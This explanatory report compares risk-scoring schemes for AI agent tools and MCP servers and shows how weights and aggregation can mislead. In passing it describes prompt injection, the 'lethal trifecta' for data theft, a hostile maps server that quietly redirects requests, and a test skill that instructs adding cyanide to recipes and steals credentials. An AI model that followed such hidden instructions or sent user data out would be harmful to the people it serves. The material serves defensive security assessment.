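# Capability-based risk scoring of software tools: weighting declared permissions, and where the scores mislead

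## Declared permissions and risk scores

A capability-based risk score is a number or grade that rates a piece of software by the access it has or asks for. A program that can run commands on a computer, send payments or read passwords rates as dangerous, and one that can only fetch a weather forecast rates as harmless, even if neither has done anything yet. Much of the current interest in these scores is due to AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task by calling outside programs. Someone who adds a program to an agent can usually read the developer's description of it but has rarely watched it run.

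### Tools, servers and skills

Here, a tool is a function or program that an AI agent or a user can call to read or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools such as calculators analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. The paper also separates narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as one that controls a web browser or runs any code it receives. This distinction matters for scoring because a single general-purpose tool can do the work of many narrow ones.

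The main open standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 because every new data source had needed its own custom connection (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with a little over 90 million in November 2025.

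An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through this protocol. Despite the name, it often runs on the user's own computer. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a user asks an agent to write documentation for some source code. The agent fetches the list of available tools from two servers, one for files and one for web pages. From the user's single instruction, the language model selects all the tool calls. It requests a file, and the agent gets the contents from the file server and returns them to the model. This repeats, perhaps with a web page or two, until the model requests that the finished document be written to disk.

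Stein found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, or about nine tools per server. Action tools made up 36% of them, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. (Downloads count installations, so they show what developers try out better than what agents do all day.)

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task such as filling in PDF forms. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a text file, SKILL.md, with a name, a description and the instructions. The agent reads the name and description at startup, the instructions when a task requires them, and any scripts after that. A skill may need no tools of its own, because its instructions can direct the agent to use tools the agent already has.

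### Promises, requests and limits

A declared permission is access that a tool states or requests in its manifest (a file listing what a program needs), description, schema or consent screen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification does not require a manifest. It defines a tool by a name, an optional plain-language description, an input schema (the parameters the tool accepts) and optional annotations, and whoever scores the tool has to infer its access from these. A tool named "delete_file" that takes a file path presumably deletes files, but a tool named "helper" that takes free text could do almost anything.

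Tool annotations come closest to a plain statement of what a tool does. They are labels by which a developer says that a tool has, or lacks, a certain property. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) describes the four that bear on risk:

- whether the tool only reads, without modifying anything
- whether its changes can be destructive, as opposed to merely adding something
- whether a second call with the same inputs is safe
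- whether it deals with an open world of outside parties, such as the web

The protocol does not enforce annotations, so a developer can label a tool read-only and write code that deletes files. The specification therefore directs client software to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first proposed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. They settled on treating every annotation as a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

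Skills have an even weaker form of declaration, an optional, experimental field called "allowed-tools", where a skill's author can list tools that the skill may use without further approval. The specification's example lists two command-line programs and file reading. According to the specification, support for the field may vary between agents, so a scorer cannot tell from the field whether a particular agent will honour it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) singled out this field when he called the whole specification "quite heavily under-specified".

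A request differs from an annotation because somebody else has to grant it. OAuth, for example, is the standard behind the consent screens where an app requests permission to read a user's calendar or send mail in the user's name. Each OAuth scope covers one part of the access to an account. The user agrees or refuses, and the service that holds the account then checks each call against what the user granted. An MCP server can also use these grants to limit which tools an agent can see. A list of scopes is better evidence of access than an annotation, but it records what the developer requested, which may be more than the tool uses.

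When an operating system enforces a permission, it limits what an app can do. A phone app without camera permission cannot switch on the camera, whatever its developer wrote in the description. Bühler and colleagues point out that MCP has nothing equivalent. The protocol defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to the application that runs the agent. In practice, many servers start as local processes of the agent and inherit its privileges. If the agent can read the user's private keys, such a server can too, even if its only declared purpose is arithmetic.

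AgentBound shows how declared permissions for MCP servers could be enforced. Each server comes with a manifest that names capabilities from a fixed list, such as reading files or opening outgoing network connections. At launch, the user narrows each capability to a particular folder or web address in a consent dialog. The server then runs inside a container, an isolated environment that blocks everything else. This keeps a file server out of other folders but doesn't prevent misuse within the limits. For example, a server with permission to delete files in one folder can still delete the wrong ones there.

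Two tools with identical permission lists can therefore pose very different risks, depending on whether the list is a promise, a request or a limit. A score that ignores this difference gives an unknown developer's promise the same weight as a restriction that the operating system enforces.

### From a list of permissions to a score

A capability is a kind of action that access makes possible, such as code execution, payment or reading credentials. Any score that starts from capabilities takes four steps:

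1. List the tool's capabilities.
2. Give each capability a weight, meaning a number of points.
3. Combine the weights into an aggregate score.
4. Read the result against bands such as low, medium and high.

The same server can get different risk ratings depending on how a scorer combines the weights of its permissions. In an invented example, a server can read files (2 points), open network connections (3 points) and run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer (5 points). Adding the weights gives 10, which is "high" if that rating starts at 8. Keeping only the largest weight gives 5, which might be "medium". Published rules differ both in their weights and in how they combine them.

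The list of permissions itself reflects choices. AgentBound's vocabulary has 18 capabilities, including separate entries for the camera, the microphone and the clipboard, but none for payments. A tool that sends cryptocurrency would probably appear as outgoing network access, plus permission to read the environment variable that stores its key. A weather tool with a paid subscription could have exactly the same entries. This vocabulary is reasonable for a system built to confine programs, but it would be a poor basis for a score meant to identify tools that move money.

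Bühler and colleagues had language models draft permission manifests from servers' source code and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers for review. Of the manifests whose developers replied, 80.9% needed no correction. So even with access to the source code, the models made at least one error in roughly one in five of these manifests, and those errors would carry over into any score based on the listed permissions.

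Scoring each server separately misses risks that come from combining tools across servers. Users routinely connect several servers to one agent. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and language models cannot reliably tell these from the user's instructions. An agent with all three capabilities can therefore follow the hidden instructions, fetch the private data and send it away. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, the danger of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the agent has.

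The best-known model for the final step is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Its current version counts 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS "is not a measure of risk", although organisations commonly use it to help decide which flaws to fix first. Unlike a CVSS score, a capability score does not depend on a flaw, so a shell tool that works perfectly still rates high.

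Scorers also need a rule for missing information. By default, MCP treats a tool without annotations as one that modifies things, perhaps destructively, and deals with the outside world. The National Vulnerability Database similarly gives a 10.0 to a flaw that a vendor announces without any details. Assuming the worst is prudent, but many MCP servers come without annotations, so a scorer who follows the defaults will put a calculator whose author skipped the optional annotations in the same class as a tool that deletes databases.

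### Danger, risk and malice

Inherent danger is the harm a capability could do if somebody misused or misdirected it, however likely that is. Risk combines possible harm with its probability. Regulators make the same distinction. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and makes risk depend on both the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it causes harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

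A score based on declared permissions can rank a safer tool as the riskier one. Suppose an employee uses a shell tool that the company's own engineers wrote and maintain, and a calculator by an unknown author, found online. The shell tool is inherently more dangerous because it can run any command, while the calculator declares only arithmetic, so the score ranks the shell tool as riskier. But suppose both run with the employee's full privileges, so that either could do $100,000 of damage, and the chance of this within a year is 1 in 10,000 for the shell tool and 1 in 500 for the calculator. The expected loss is then $10 for the shell tool and $200 for the calculator. Running the calculator in a container without files or network access would reduce its expected loss to nearly zero, whoever wrote it.

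The probabilities are made up, and the one for the shell tool could easily be too low. Trust in the engineers is a reason to doubt that they meant harm, but it does little to reduce the risk of prompt injection. A single planted instruction may be enough to make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data. If the company's agent reads the open web all day, 1 in 10,000 looks too low.

Users can take a capability score as a judgment of how much damage a tool could do, how likely it is to cause harm, or whether it is malicious. Declared permissions bear most directly on possible damage. To estimate that damage, a scorer needs a complete and preferably enforced list of what the tool can access, and some idea of what could be lost through that access. A tool with permission to send payments can do more damage with a company's payroll account than with an account holding $50.

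Estimating the likelihood of harm requires data on how many tools of a given kind were in use, for how long, and how many of them led to harm. No manifest contains this data. It also depends on the setting, since the same tool may be safe with an agent that reads only internal documents and unsafe with one that reads strangers' emails.

Whether a tool is malicious depends on what its code does and what its author intended. Bühler and colleagues reproduce part of a hostile "Google Maps" server whose tool descriptions show no obvious ill intent. One of its functions assembles a different internet address from character codes and sends the request there instead of to Google. An honest maps server also needs outgoing network access, so the two could declare the same capability and get the same score. Telling them apart requires reading the code or watching the traffic. Many scanners (software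 that inspects a tool, server or skill and returns warnings, a score or a verdict) do some of this as well as listing access, so a single grade may combine possible damage with signs of malice.

How much harm the confusion does depends on how people use the score. A security team may use it to order its reviews, so that people look first at the tools with the most access. Possible damage is a sensible guide for that, and a wrong score mostly means that a tool waits too long for review. A score can also inform users when they approve a tool or a call, though according to the Model Context Protocol Blog in March 2026, no known MCP client showed even the existing annotations in its approval prompts. A user who sees "high risk" there will naturally read it as a statement about likelihood. The most demanding use is a deployment gate, a rule that admits a tool, blocks it or sends it for review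 by comparing its score with a threshold. A gate that uses only declared permissions could block the company's shell tool and admit the unknown calculator.

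## How published scoring rules turn access into a number

Published scoring rules use different evidence. Some use only a tool's name and description, some use code, and one depends mostly on who can reach the tool and what data it returns. Applying the rules to one example makes them easier to compare. Suppose an MCP server for a code-hosting service offers a tool named "delete_repository", described as "Permanently deletes a repository". (A repository is a project's source code together with its history of changes.) The tool takes the owner's name and the repository's name as inputs, and all it does is delete the repository.

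### Action words and red flags

Lunar.dev's *Risk Scoring* describes how MCPX, a product that companies use to approve and monitor MCP tools, scores the tools in its catalogue. MCPX gives each tool a quick score by pattern matching, starting with the type of action, such as read, write, update, deploy, delete or destroy. Action weights run from 1, for listing items or checking a status, to 100, for destroying items. MCPX also weights the tool's category (data, infrastructure, code or system monitoring) and red flags in its description, such as signs of file access, secrets, network operations, code execution and control over cloud services. These weights "compound onto the action score".

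A language model produces a second score. When an administrator evaluates a server in MCPX's sandbox before admitting it to the company's catalogue, the model rates each tool from 0 to 100 against a rubric and writes a reason for the rating.

The example tool falls under "delete" and probably under the category "code", and its short description contains no obvious red flag. Its score can't be calculated, because Lunar.dev publishes weights only for the two ends of the scale. The weight for "delete" is presumably near the top. The category weights, the cut-offs between risk tiers and the model's rubric are unpublished, and "compound" could mean adding or multiplying. If the weight for "delete" were, say, 70, adding a category weight of 5 would give 75, while multiplying by a category weight of 1.3 would give 91.

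Even without these numbers, it is clear that the rule can give a lower risk score to a developer who explains less about what the tool does. Suppose the developer changes the description to "Permanently deletes a repository by sending a network request with your access token". The more informative text would probably match the red flags for network operations and secrets, so the score would rise although the code is the same. The choice of verb may matter too, since "destroy" has the maximum weight and "delete" has a different one.

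Boomi's *Risk scoring* describes the same two layers and weights, in nearly identical wording, for another product, MCP Gateway. The two products probably share a scoring engine. If so, a company that checks a tool in both does not get two independent scores.

### Exposure and returned data

The security platform Traceable has a rule that looks much more like a conventional risk assessment. Traceable's *MCP Risk Score* and Harness' *MCP Risk Score* both document it. The platform calculates the likelihood and impact of an exploit separately, then looks the pair up in a table that gives a score from 0 to 10.

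Likelihood rises if outsiders can reach the tool, if authentication (the check on who is calling) is weak or missing, and if the connection is unencrypted. It also rises with the severity of the worst issue the platform has detected on the tool. The customer's policies determine how severe each issue is. Impact depends on the sensitivity of the data the tool returns, rated on four levels, and on labels such as "Sensitive" or "Critical" that mark the tool's importance. If a tool has several labels, only the highest-valued one counts.

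Customers can edit all these values, including the lookup table, and can switch off any contributor. Harness says the defaults follow "industry standards", but the documentation doesn't name the standards, and its text gives no default numbers, only screenshots of the settings. Scores from different companies therefore can't be compared unless the companies have kept the defaults.

The documentation's introduction lists "operational capability" among the contributors to the score, but the detailed lists under likelihood and impact don't include it. The delete_repository tool returns little more than a confirmation, so its response data would probably count as low in sensitivity. On an internal server with strong authentication and no detected issues, its likelihood would also be low. Unless somebody has given it a label with a high value, the tool would probably get a low score even though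 it can erase years of work.

Traceable's rule accounts for the setting, which a list of permissions leaves out. The same deletion tool would rightly score higher on an open server without authentication. But authentication mainly keeps out strangers, and an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page has usually logged in with valid credentials.

### Points for suspicious patterns

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* scans agent skills, and its README gives most of the scoring rule. The scanner searches a skill's text and code for 64 patterns. Each match adds 50 points if its severity is critical, 25 if high, 10 if medium and 5 if low. If the skill has executable scripts, the scanner multiplies the points by 1.3. It recommends "SAFE" for a total of up to 20, "CAUTION" for 21 to 50 and "DO NOT INSTALL" for anything higher.

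Most of the patterns are signs of an attack or of careless programming, such as hidden instructions, known malware or outdated components. Only a few deal directly with declared permissions. Code that uses a capability missing from the skill's permission list is rated high, and a skill with detectable capabilities but no permission list is rated medium. A list with wildcards, such as "all", is also rated medium, and a permission that the code never uses is rated low. These patterns measure how correctly a skill declares its access, regardless of how much access it has. A skill that declares shell access and uses it gets no points from them, though the shell call can match another pattern worth 25 points.

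The score in the README's example doesn't match its point values. The example gives 78 to a skill with two high findings in a script, but two high findings add up to 50 points, or 65 with the multiplier. The README's list of patterns also rates one of these findings, sending data to an outside address, as only medium. With that rating the total is 45.5, which would change the recommendation from "DO NOT INSTALL" to "CAUTION".

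GreenNode, in a tutorial on the scanner, traced the calculation through the code of version 2.8.1 and found three rules that the README leaves out:

- The scanner multiplies each finding by its confidence in that finding, between 0 and 1.
- A second match of the same pattern counts half, a third counts a quarter, and later ones count nothing.
- The 1.3 multiplier applies only to findings inside executable files.

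The tutorial's test case is a cooking assistant that comes with the scanner's source code. Its instructions tell the agent to add cyanide to every recipe, and its script collects passwords and access keys and sends them to an outside server. The README's points add up to 115 even before the multiplier, which would mean the maximum of 100. The scanner's actual score was 93:

| Finding | Points | Repeat weight | Confidence | Script multiplier | Contribution |
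|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | 50 | 1 | 0.95 | none | 47.50 |
| Script collects keys and passwords | 25 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 22.75 |
| Script sends data out, first match | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 9.10 |
| Script sends data out, second match | 10 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 5.20 |
| Script sends data out, third match | 10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 1.95 |
| No declared permissions | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | none | 7.00 |
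| Total | | | | | 93.50 |

Only 7 of the 93.5 points come from declared permissions. The other 86.5 come from the content of the instructions and the code, so the 93 mostly reflects how malicious the tool appears. The three matches for sending data out all refer to the same line of the script, which fits three search patterns. The cyanide instruction on its own would score 47.5, which is rated only "CAUTION".

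NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* has a stricter policy for releases, which blocks any skill with a critical or high finding until somebody fixes the problem or formally accepts it. The cyanide instruction would block a release whatever the total score. So would a single high finding, which on its own scores 25 points and gets the recommendation "CAUTION". Anyone who quotes a SkillSpector result should therefore say whether it is the total score or the severity of the worst finding.

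SkillSpector rates whole skills, so it can score delete_repository only as part of one. A skill's script might delete a repository by starting the code host's command-line program. None of the 64 patterns is about deletion, but starting an external program is a high finding, so by the README's points the skill gets 25 × 1.3 = 32.5, or "CAUTION". A script that only lists the user's repositories through the same program would get the same score. If the skill has no script and tells the agent to call an existing delete_repository tool, it might match no pattern, or it might match the one for high-impact decisions without human approval. An optional second pass, in which a language model compares the skill's claims with its code, might also raise a warning.

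### Categories for counting tools

To survey 177,436 MCP tools, Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify them. The model received each tool's name, description and input schema, along with a summary of the server's documentation, and assigned the tool one of eleven functions, grouped under perception, reasoning and action. Running code, logging in, making phone calls and operating a robot are all action functions.

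The stakes ratings come from occupational data. The model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which links the tool to an occupation. O\*NET surveys workers about how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances, and rates each occupation from 0 to 100. Stein treats ratings below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

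A tool inherits the stakes of the job it supports, which may be misleading. Stein notes that medical tools typically process images and do not authorise prescriptions, yet they would share the high stakes of a medical occupation. The link to an occupation also depends on matching at the level of individual tasks, where the matching is least reliable. These bands are useful for finding clusters of tools in sensitive fields, such as finance, but much less useful for judging any one tool.

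Stein's scale for payments is closer to a real capability score. It rates a server's payment autonomy in five steps:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: information only, such as a payment history
- 2: creation of payment requests or links
- 3: payment through a third party such as Stripe or PayPal
- 4: direct payment, for example on a blockchain

The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the scale measures a server's purpose, which can understate its access. Desktop Commander, a worked example in the model's instructions, can run any command on the user's computer. It gets a 0 because it isn't "payment focused", although an agent with shell access and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can make payments. Another worked example, a server with almost no documentation, gets a 0 for payments but the broader of the two labels for its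 environment, so missing information is treated inconsistently, as harmless on the first scale but as wide access on the second.

To test the labels, Stein had 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning classify 100 tools or servers each, without seeing the model's answers:

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
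| Broad field of work, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Payment autonomy | 83% | 0.42 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Payment autonomy has the highest percentage but a modest kappa, probably because most servers have no payment function and raters can easily agree on those. The distinction between perception, reasoning and action is the most dependable of the four. But all these figures compare the model with human readers, so both can agree on the wrong label if a description is wrong.

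An error rate of about one in five is tolerable for the study's main trend, the rise of action tools from 27% to 65% of downloads. If mistakes were equally common throughout the period, they would make the rise look smaller than it was. Stein's download counts are a bigger concern. They cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Someone who installs a browser server only to read web pages also adds to the count for its clicking and typing tools. This may have exaggerated the increase, which came mainly from browser and computer-control tools.

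Stein's scheme would label delete_repository as an action tool with a narrow purpose, a payment autonomy of 0 and, like most tools for software work, probably medium stakes. A tool that creates an empty repository would get the same labels. Stein suggests that future versions could separate actions by how reversible they are, which would distinguish the two tools.

### An agent's settings

An agent's configuration also affects what its tools can do. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, proposed a way to rate it from source code, without running the agent. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher:

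- actions: conversation only, pre-configured tools, or free code execution
- environment: constrained, inside a container, or with access to both the internet and the local machine
- orchestration: a fixed sequence of steps, a flexible but limited one, or one without a limit
- human involvement: the agent always consults the user, only about when to stop, or never
- observability: displays for the user, logs, or no logs

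For each attribute, the raters searched the code for particular settings. For example, an application counts as "higher" on actions unless its developer has explicitly switched off code execution. A missing setting therefore leads to the worst rating, as a missing annotation does under MCP's defaults. The assumption is better founded here because the raters can check in the code what a missing setting does.

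Three researchers rated ten AutoGen applications. They rated eight "higher" on actions and none "lower", and found that seven never consulted the user in at least the main part of their work. Kappa was 0.64 across all attributes, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. It was 0.65 for whether the application consulted a human, but only 0.30 for actions, the lowest of the five attributes. Developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so the main setting doesn't cover everything an application can do. Ten applications are a small sample, but the result is discouraging for capability scores, because the researchers often disagreed about what the software could do even with the source code available.

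An agent that has delete_repository as a registered tool, with code execution switched off, would rate "middle" on actions, and so would an agent whose only tool is a web search. Running the agent in a container would do little to protect the repository, which is on somebody else's server, because containers can reach the internet by default. On human involvement, an agent that consults its user before each step rates lower than one that never does, and for a deletion tool this consultation is probably the most important safeguard. Cihon and colleagues keep the five ratings separate, so a reader can still see this difference, which a total would hide.

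### Low, medium and high

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* contains the simplest scheme. The guide, released in April 2025 (Werner, *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, 2025), advises developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk. It gives four example factors: whether the tool can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it requires, and its financial impact. The rating can trigger an automatic response, such as a pause for further checks before a high-risk function runs, or a handover to a human.

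The guide has no weights, no thresholds and no rule for conflicting factors. A refund tool limited to $20 has write access and moves money, but the sums are small and the company could probably recover them, so one team following the guide might rate the tool low risk and another medium. Stanford's risk levels for AI systems are a little more definite, with read-only access as one of the criteria for "low".

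The lack of detail hardly matters for delete_repository. The tool has write access, its effect is permanent according to its description, and it normally requires an owner's or administrator's permissions. Only the financial impact depends on the repository. Most developers would rate the tool high, and no other scheme here separates it so clearly from a tool that creates repositories. OpenAI's scheme relies on someone who knows the tool to rate it, which is practical for an agent with ten tools but impossible for a registry with 177,436.

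The guide also recommends human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Oversight therefore depends partly on the agent's record, while a rating based on the four factors would stay the same as that record improved.

### Two tools in different orders

Many users need a ranking more than a number, and the schemes rank tools differently. We can compare delete_repository with a second invented tool, get_salaries, which returns every employee's salary and changes nothing. Both run on the same internal server with strong authentication, and nobody has labelled either one.

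| Scheme | Which tool ranks higher | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| MCPX, pattern score | probably delete_repository | weight of the action |
| Traceable | get_salaries | sensitivity of the returned data |
| SkillSpector, each tool packaged as a script | equal if both scripts make the same kinds of calls | patterns in the code |
| Stein, direct impact | delete_repository | action against perception |
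| Cihon and colleagues, actions | equal | both are pre-configured tools |
| OpenAI | probably delete_repository | write access and reversibility |

Each of these results is reasonable, since a leak of salaries and the loss of a repository are different kinds of damage. Traceable's order would better suit a company that fears leaks, and OpenAI's would better suit one that fears sabotage. For the deletion tool, the most useful fact may be whether anyone keeps a backup, because a recent copy might reduce the loss to an afternoon's work. A developer who follows OpenAI's guide could consider the backup under reversibility, but none of the automated scores has a field for it.

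## What the arithmetic of adding up danger allows

The way a scorer combines the weights of several tools can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the weights.

### Sums, means and maxima

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scoring rule for AI agents at financial institutions. They sort tools into four classes, each with a weight:

- 0.5 for reading internal data, such as a company's own database
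- 1 for reading from an external service, such as a market data feed
- 2.5 for changes that someone can reverse, such as writing a draft
- 5 for irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer

The rule counts the tools that an agent has registered and ignores how often the agent calls them, so it scores access and not behaviour. Here is what three ways of combining the weights do to three invented servers:

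| Server | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: 40 tools that read internal notes | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payments: one tool for wire transfers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed: one transfer tool and nine internal readers | 9.5 | 0.95 | 5 |

Summing makes the notes server look four times as dangerous as the payment server. Averaging makes the payment server look by far the most dangerous, and the mixed server almost as harmless as the notes server. Taking the maximum gives the payment and mixed servers the same score.

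The mean is the worst of the three. The mixed server can do everything the payment server can and can also read internal data, yet its mean is less than a fifth of the payment server's. A developer can lower a server's score just by adding harmless tools.

A sum gives the developer the opposite incentive, to merge tools. Merging the 40 note-reading tools into one that accepts any search would cut the sum from 20 to 0.5 without changing what the agent can read. A sum therefore favours general-purpose tools, whose access is harder to judge from a description.

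Adding makes sense for some quantities, such as expected losses in money. If a transfer tool loses $500 a year on average and each reader loses $50, ten readers are as costly as one transfer tool. The weights 5 and 0.5 imply this ratio, but Narayanan and Nagaraj give no loss data to support it. Tools on one server also tend to overlap, so forty tools that open the same notes don't expose forty times as much information.

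Padding and merging have little effect on a maximum, but it ignores everything except the worst tool. A server with ten different irreversible tools therefore gets the same score of 5 as a server with one. This is acceptable for an alarm but doesn't help someone choose between two servers that both set it off.

Weights for code flaws raise the same problem. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of security weaknesses in MCP servers, scores each server using weights of 5 points for a high-severity weakness, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a low one. If the points are added, five low-severity lapses in security hygiene count as much as one high-severity weakness that gives an attacker a direct way in.

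### A cap on the total

Narayanan and Nagaraj designed their rule to stop long tool lists from dominating the score. They cap the sum of the weights at 20 and blend it with two human judgments:

T = the sum of the weights, or 20 if the sum is higher

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The impact, I, runs from 1 for only retrieving information to 10 for direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. The autonomy, A, runs from 1 if a human approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. The highest possible R is 38. Agents with an R of 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, which gets the strictest checks. Those with an R of at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

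The test case is an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. The tools' weights add up to 30, which the cap reduces to 20. With an impact (I) of 2 and an autonomy (A) of 1, R is 9.2, well inside Tier 3. Simply adding the uncapped weights to I × A would have given 32, close to the scores of agents that make consequential decisions.

To try the formula on the three invented servers, suppose that each belongs to a separate agent with no other tools. The cap alone changes nothing, because the notes server's sum is exactly 20. Any correction has to come from impact and autonomy:

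| Agent | R if a human approves every action | R at full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notes (I = 1) | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Payments (I = 10) | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed (I = 10) | 9.8 | 33.8 |

At full autonomy, the ranking is sensible. With human approval, an agent that searches notes ranks as riskier than one that wires money. Approval makes transfers much safer, but it is unlikely to make them safer than reading notes. The payment agent's 8.0 is an upper limit, since it assumes an impact of 10, which is meant for agents without human confirmation. Approval lowers both I and A, so the formula counts it twice. All these agents are in Tier 3 when a human approves every action, so the tiers alone don't show the odd ranking.

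The paper calls its score "provably immune to tool-count inflation", which overstates the proof. The proof shows only that the tool term adds at most 8 points, too few to reach Tier 2 without points from impact and autonomy. Harmless tools can still move an agent up a tier if it is already close to the boundary. Suppose the payment agent has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4, meaning that routine actions go unreviewed. It scores 26.0, in Tier 2. Adding thirteen harmless internal readers would raise T from 5 to 11.5 and R to 28.6, in Tier 1.

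Narayanan and Nagaraj applied the formula to a simulated inventory of 17 agents with assigned values. The simulation confirms that the formula works as designed, but it can't show whether Tier 1 agents cause more harm than Tier 3 agents.

SkillSpector's discount for repeats works better on these servers than the cap. It counts the first repeat at half, the second at a quarter and the rest at nothing. If we treat tools of the same class as repeats, the notes server scores 0.875, the payment server 5 and the mixed server 5.875. The nine readers still add to the mixed server's score, but even forty readers would score less than one wire transfer tool.

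A cap can also limit how good a score may be. *mcpxray*, an open-source scanner, starts each MCP server at 100 and deducts 20 points for an error, 6 for a warning and 1 for a minor remark. Errors include dangerous capabilities, such as running shell commands, as well as leaked passwords and hidden instructions. Most warnings are about sloppy definitions. Any error caps the score at 60, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide it.

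In the scanner's documentation, an example server with no errors but seven warnings, for faults such as missing descriptions, scores 58. A server with a single error, such as a leaked password, would score 60. The cap keeps the server with the error out of the good grades but doesn't stop it from outscoring the server with only warnings. *mcpxray* also gives a traffic-light verdict based only on the worst finding, which ranks the two servers correctly, with red for the leaked password and yellow for the missing descriptions.

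### Ten factors on top of CVSS

The best-known attempt to score agents' risks is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS rates a particular flaw in an agent, which a pure capability score does not. It starts from the flaw's CVSS severity rating and adds points for the agent's properties, because the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts by itself.

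The scorer first rates ten factors as 0 (none), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full) and adds them up. The factors are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and self-modification. Two formulas then give the result:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

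The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is how much the agent's properties add to the flaw's rating. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that attackers already exploit, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration and 0.5 for a theoretical one. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. By default, the scorer uses a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.

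Tool access is one of ten equal factors, even though OWASP's experts ranked tool misuse first among the ten risks that the system covers. An agent whose tools are all read-only gets a 0 for this factor, and one with broad control over databases or cloud services gets a 1. With the default settings, going from 0 to 1 raises the final score by 0.097 × (10 − CVSS). That is 0.77 points for a flaw with a CVSS rating of 2.1, and 0.06 points for one with a rating of 9.4.

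OWASP's example of tool misuse starts with a rating of 9.4. An attacker gives malicious instructions to a public-facing agent that can generate and run code on internal systems. The factors add up to 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52 and the final score is 9.9. If we set the tool factor to 0, the score is 9.87, which still rounds to 9.9.

Tool access also affects the starting CVSS rating. OWASP justifies the 9.4 partly by the agent's ability to execute code and its connection to internal development tools, so a scorer who removed the tools would have to lower that rating too. But anyone who changes only the factor called "tools" will get nearly the same score for a very different agent.

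Strong safeguards would cut the example's score from 9.9 to 6.6, over fifty times the effect of the tool factor. Because they multiply the score by 0.67, even a 10 would fall to 6.7, so every possible flaw would be in the medium band or below. OWASP describes the CVSS rating as the baseline "risk floor", yet 6.6 is far below the example's CVSS rating of 9.4. The system's designers chose 0.67 by consensus, and OWASP calls it provisional.

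All ten official examples use the default settings:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | Critical |
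| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 | High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | Critical |
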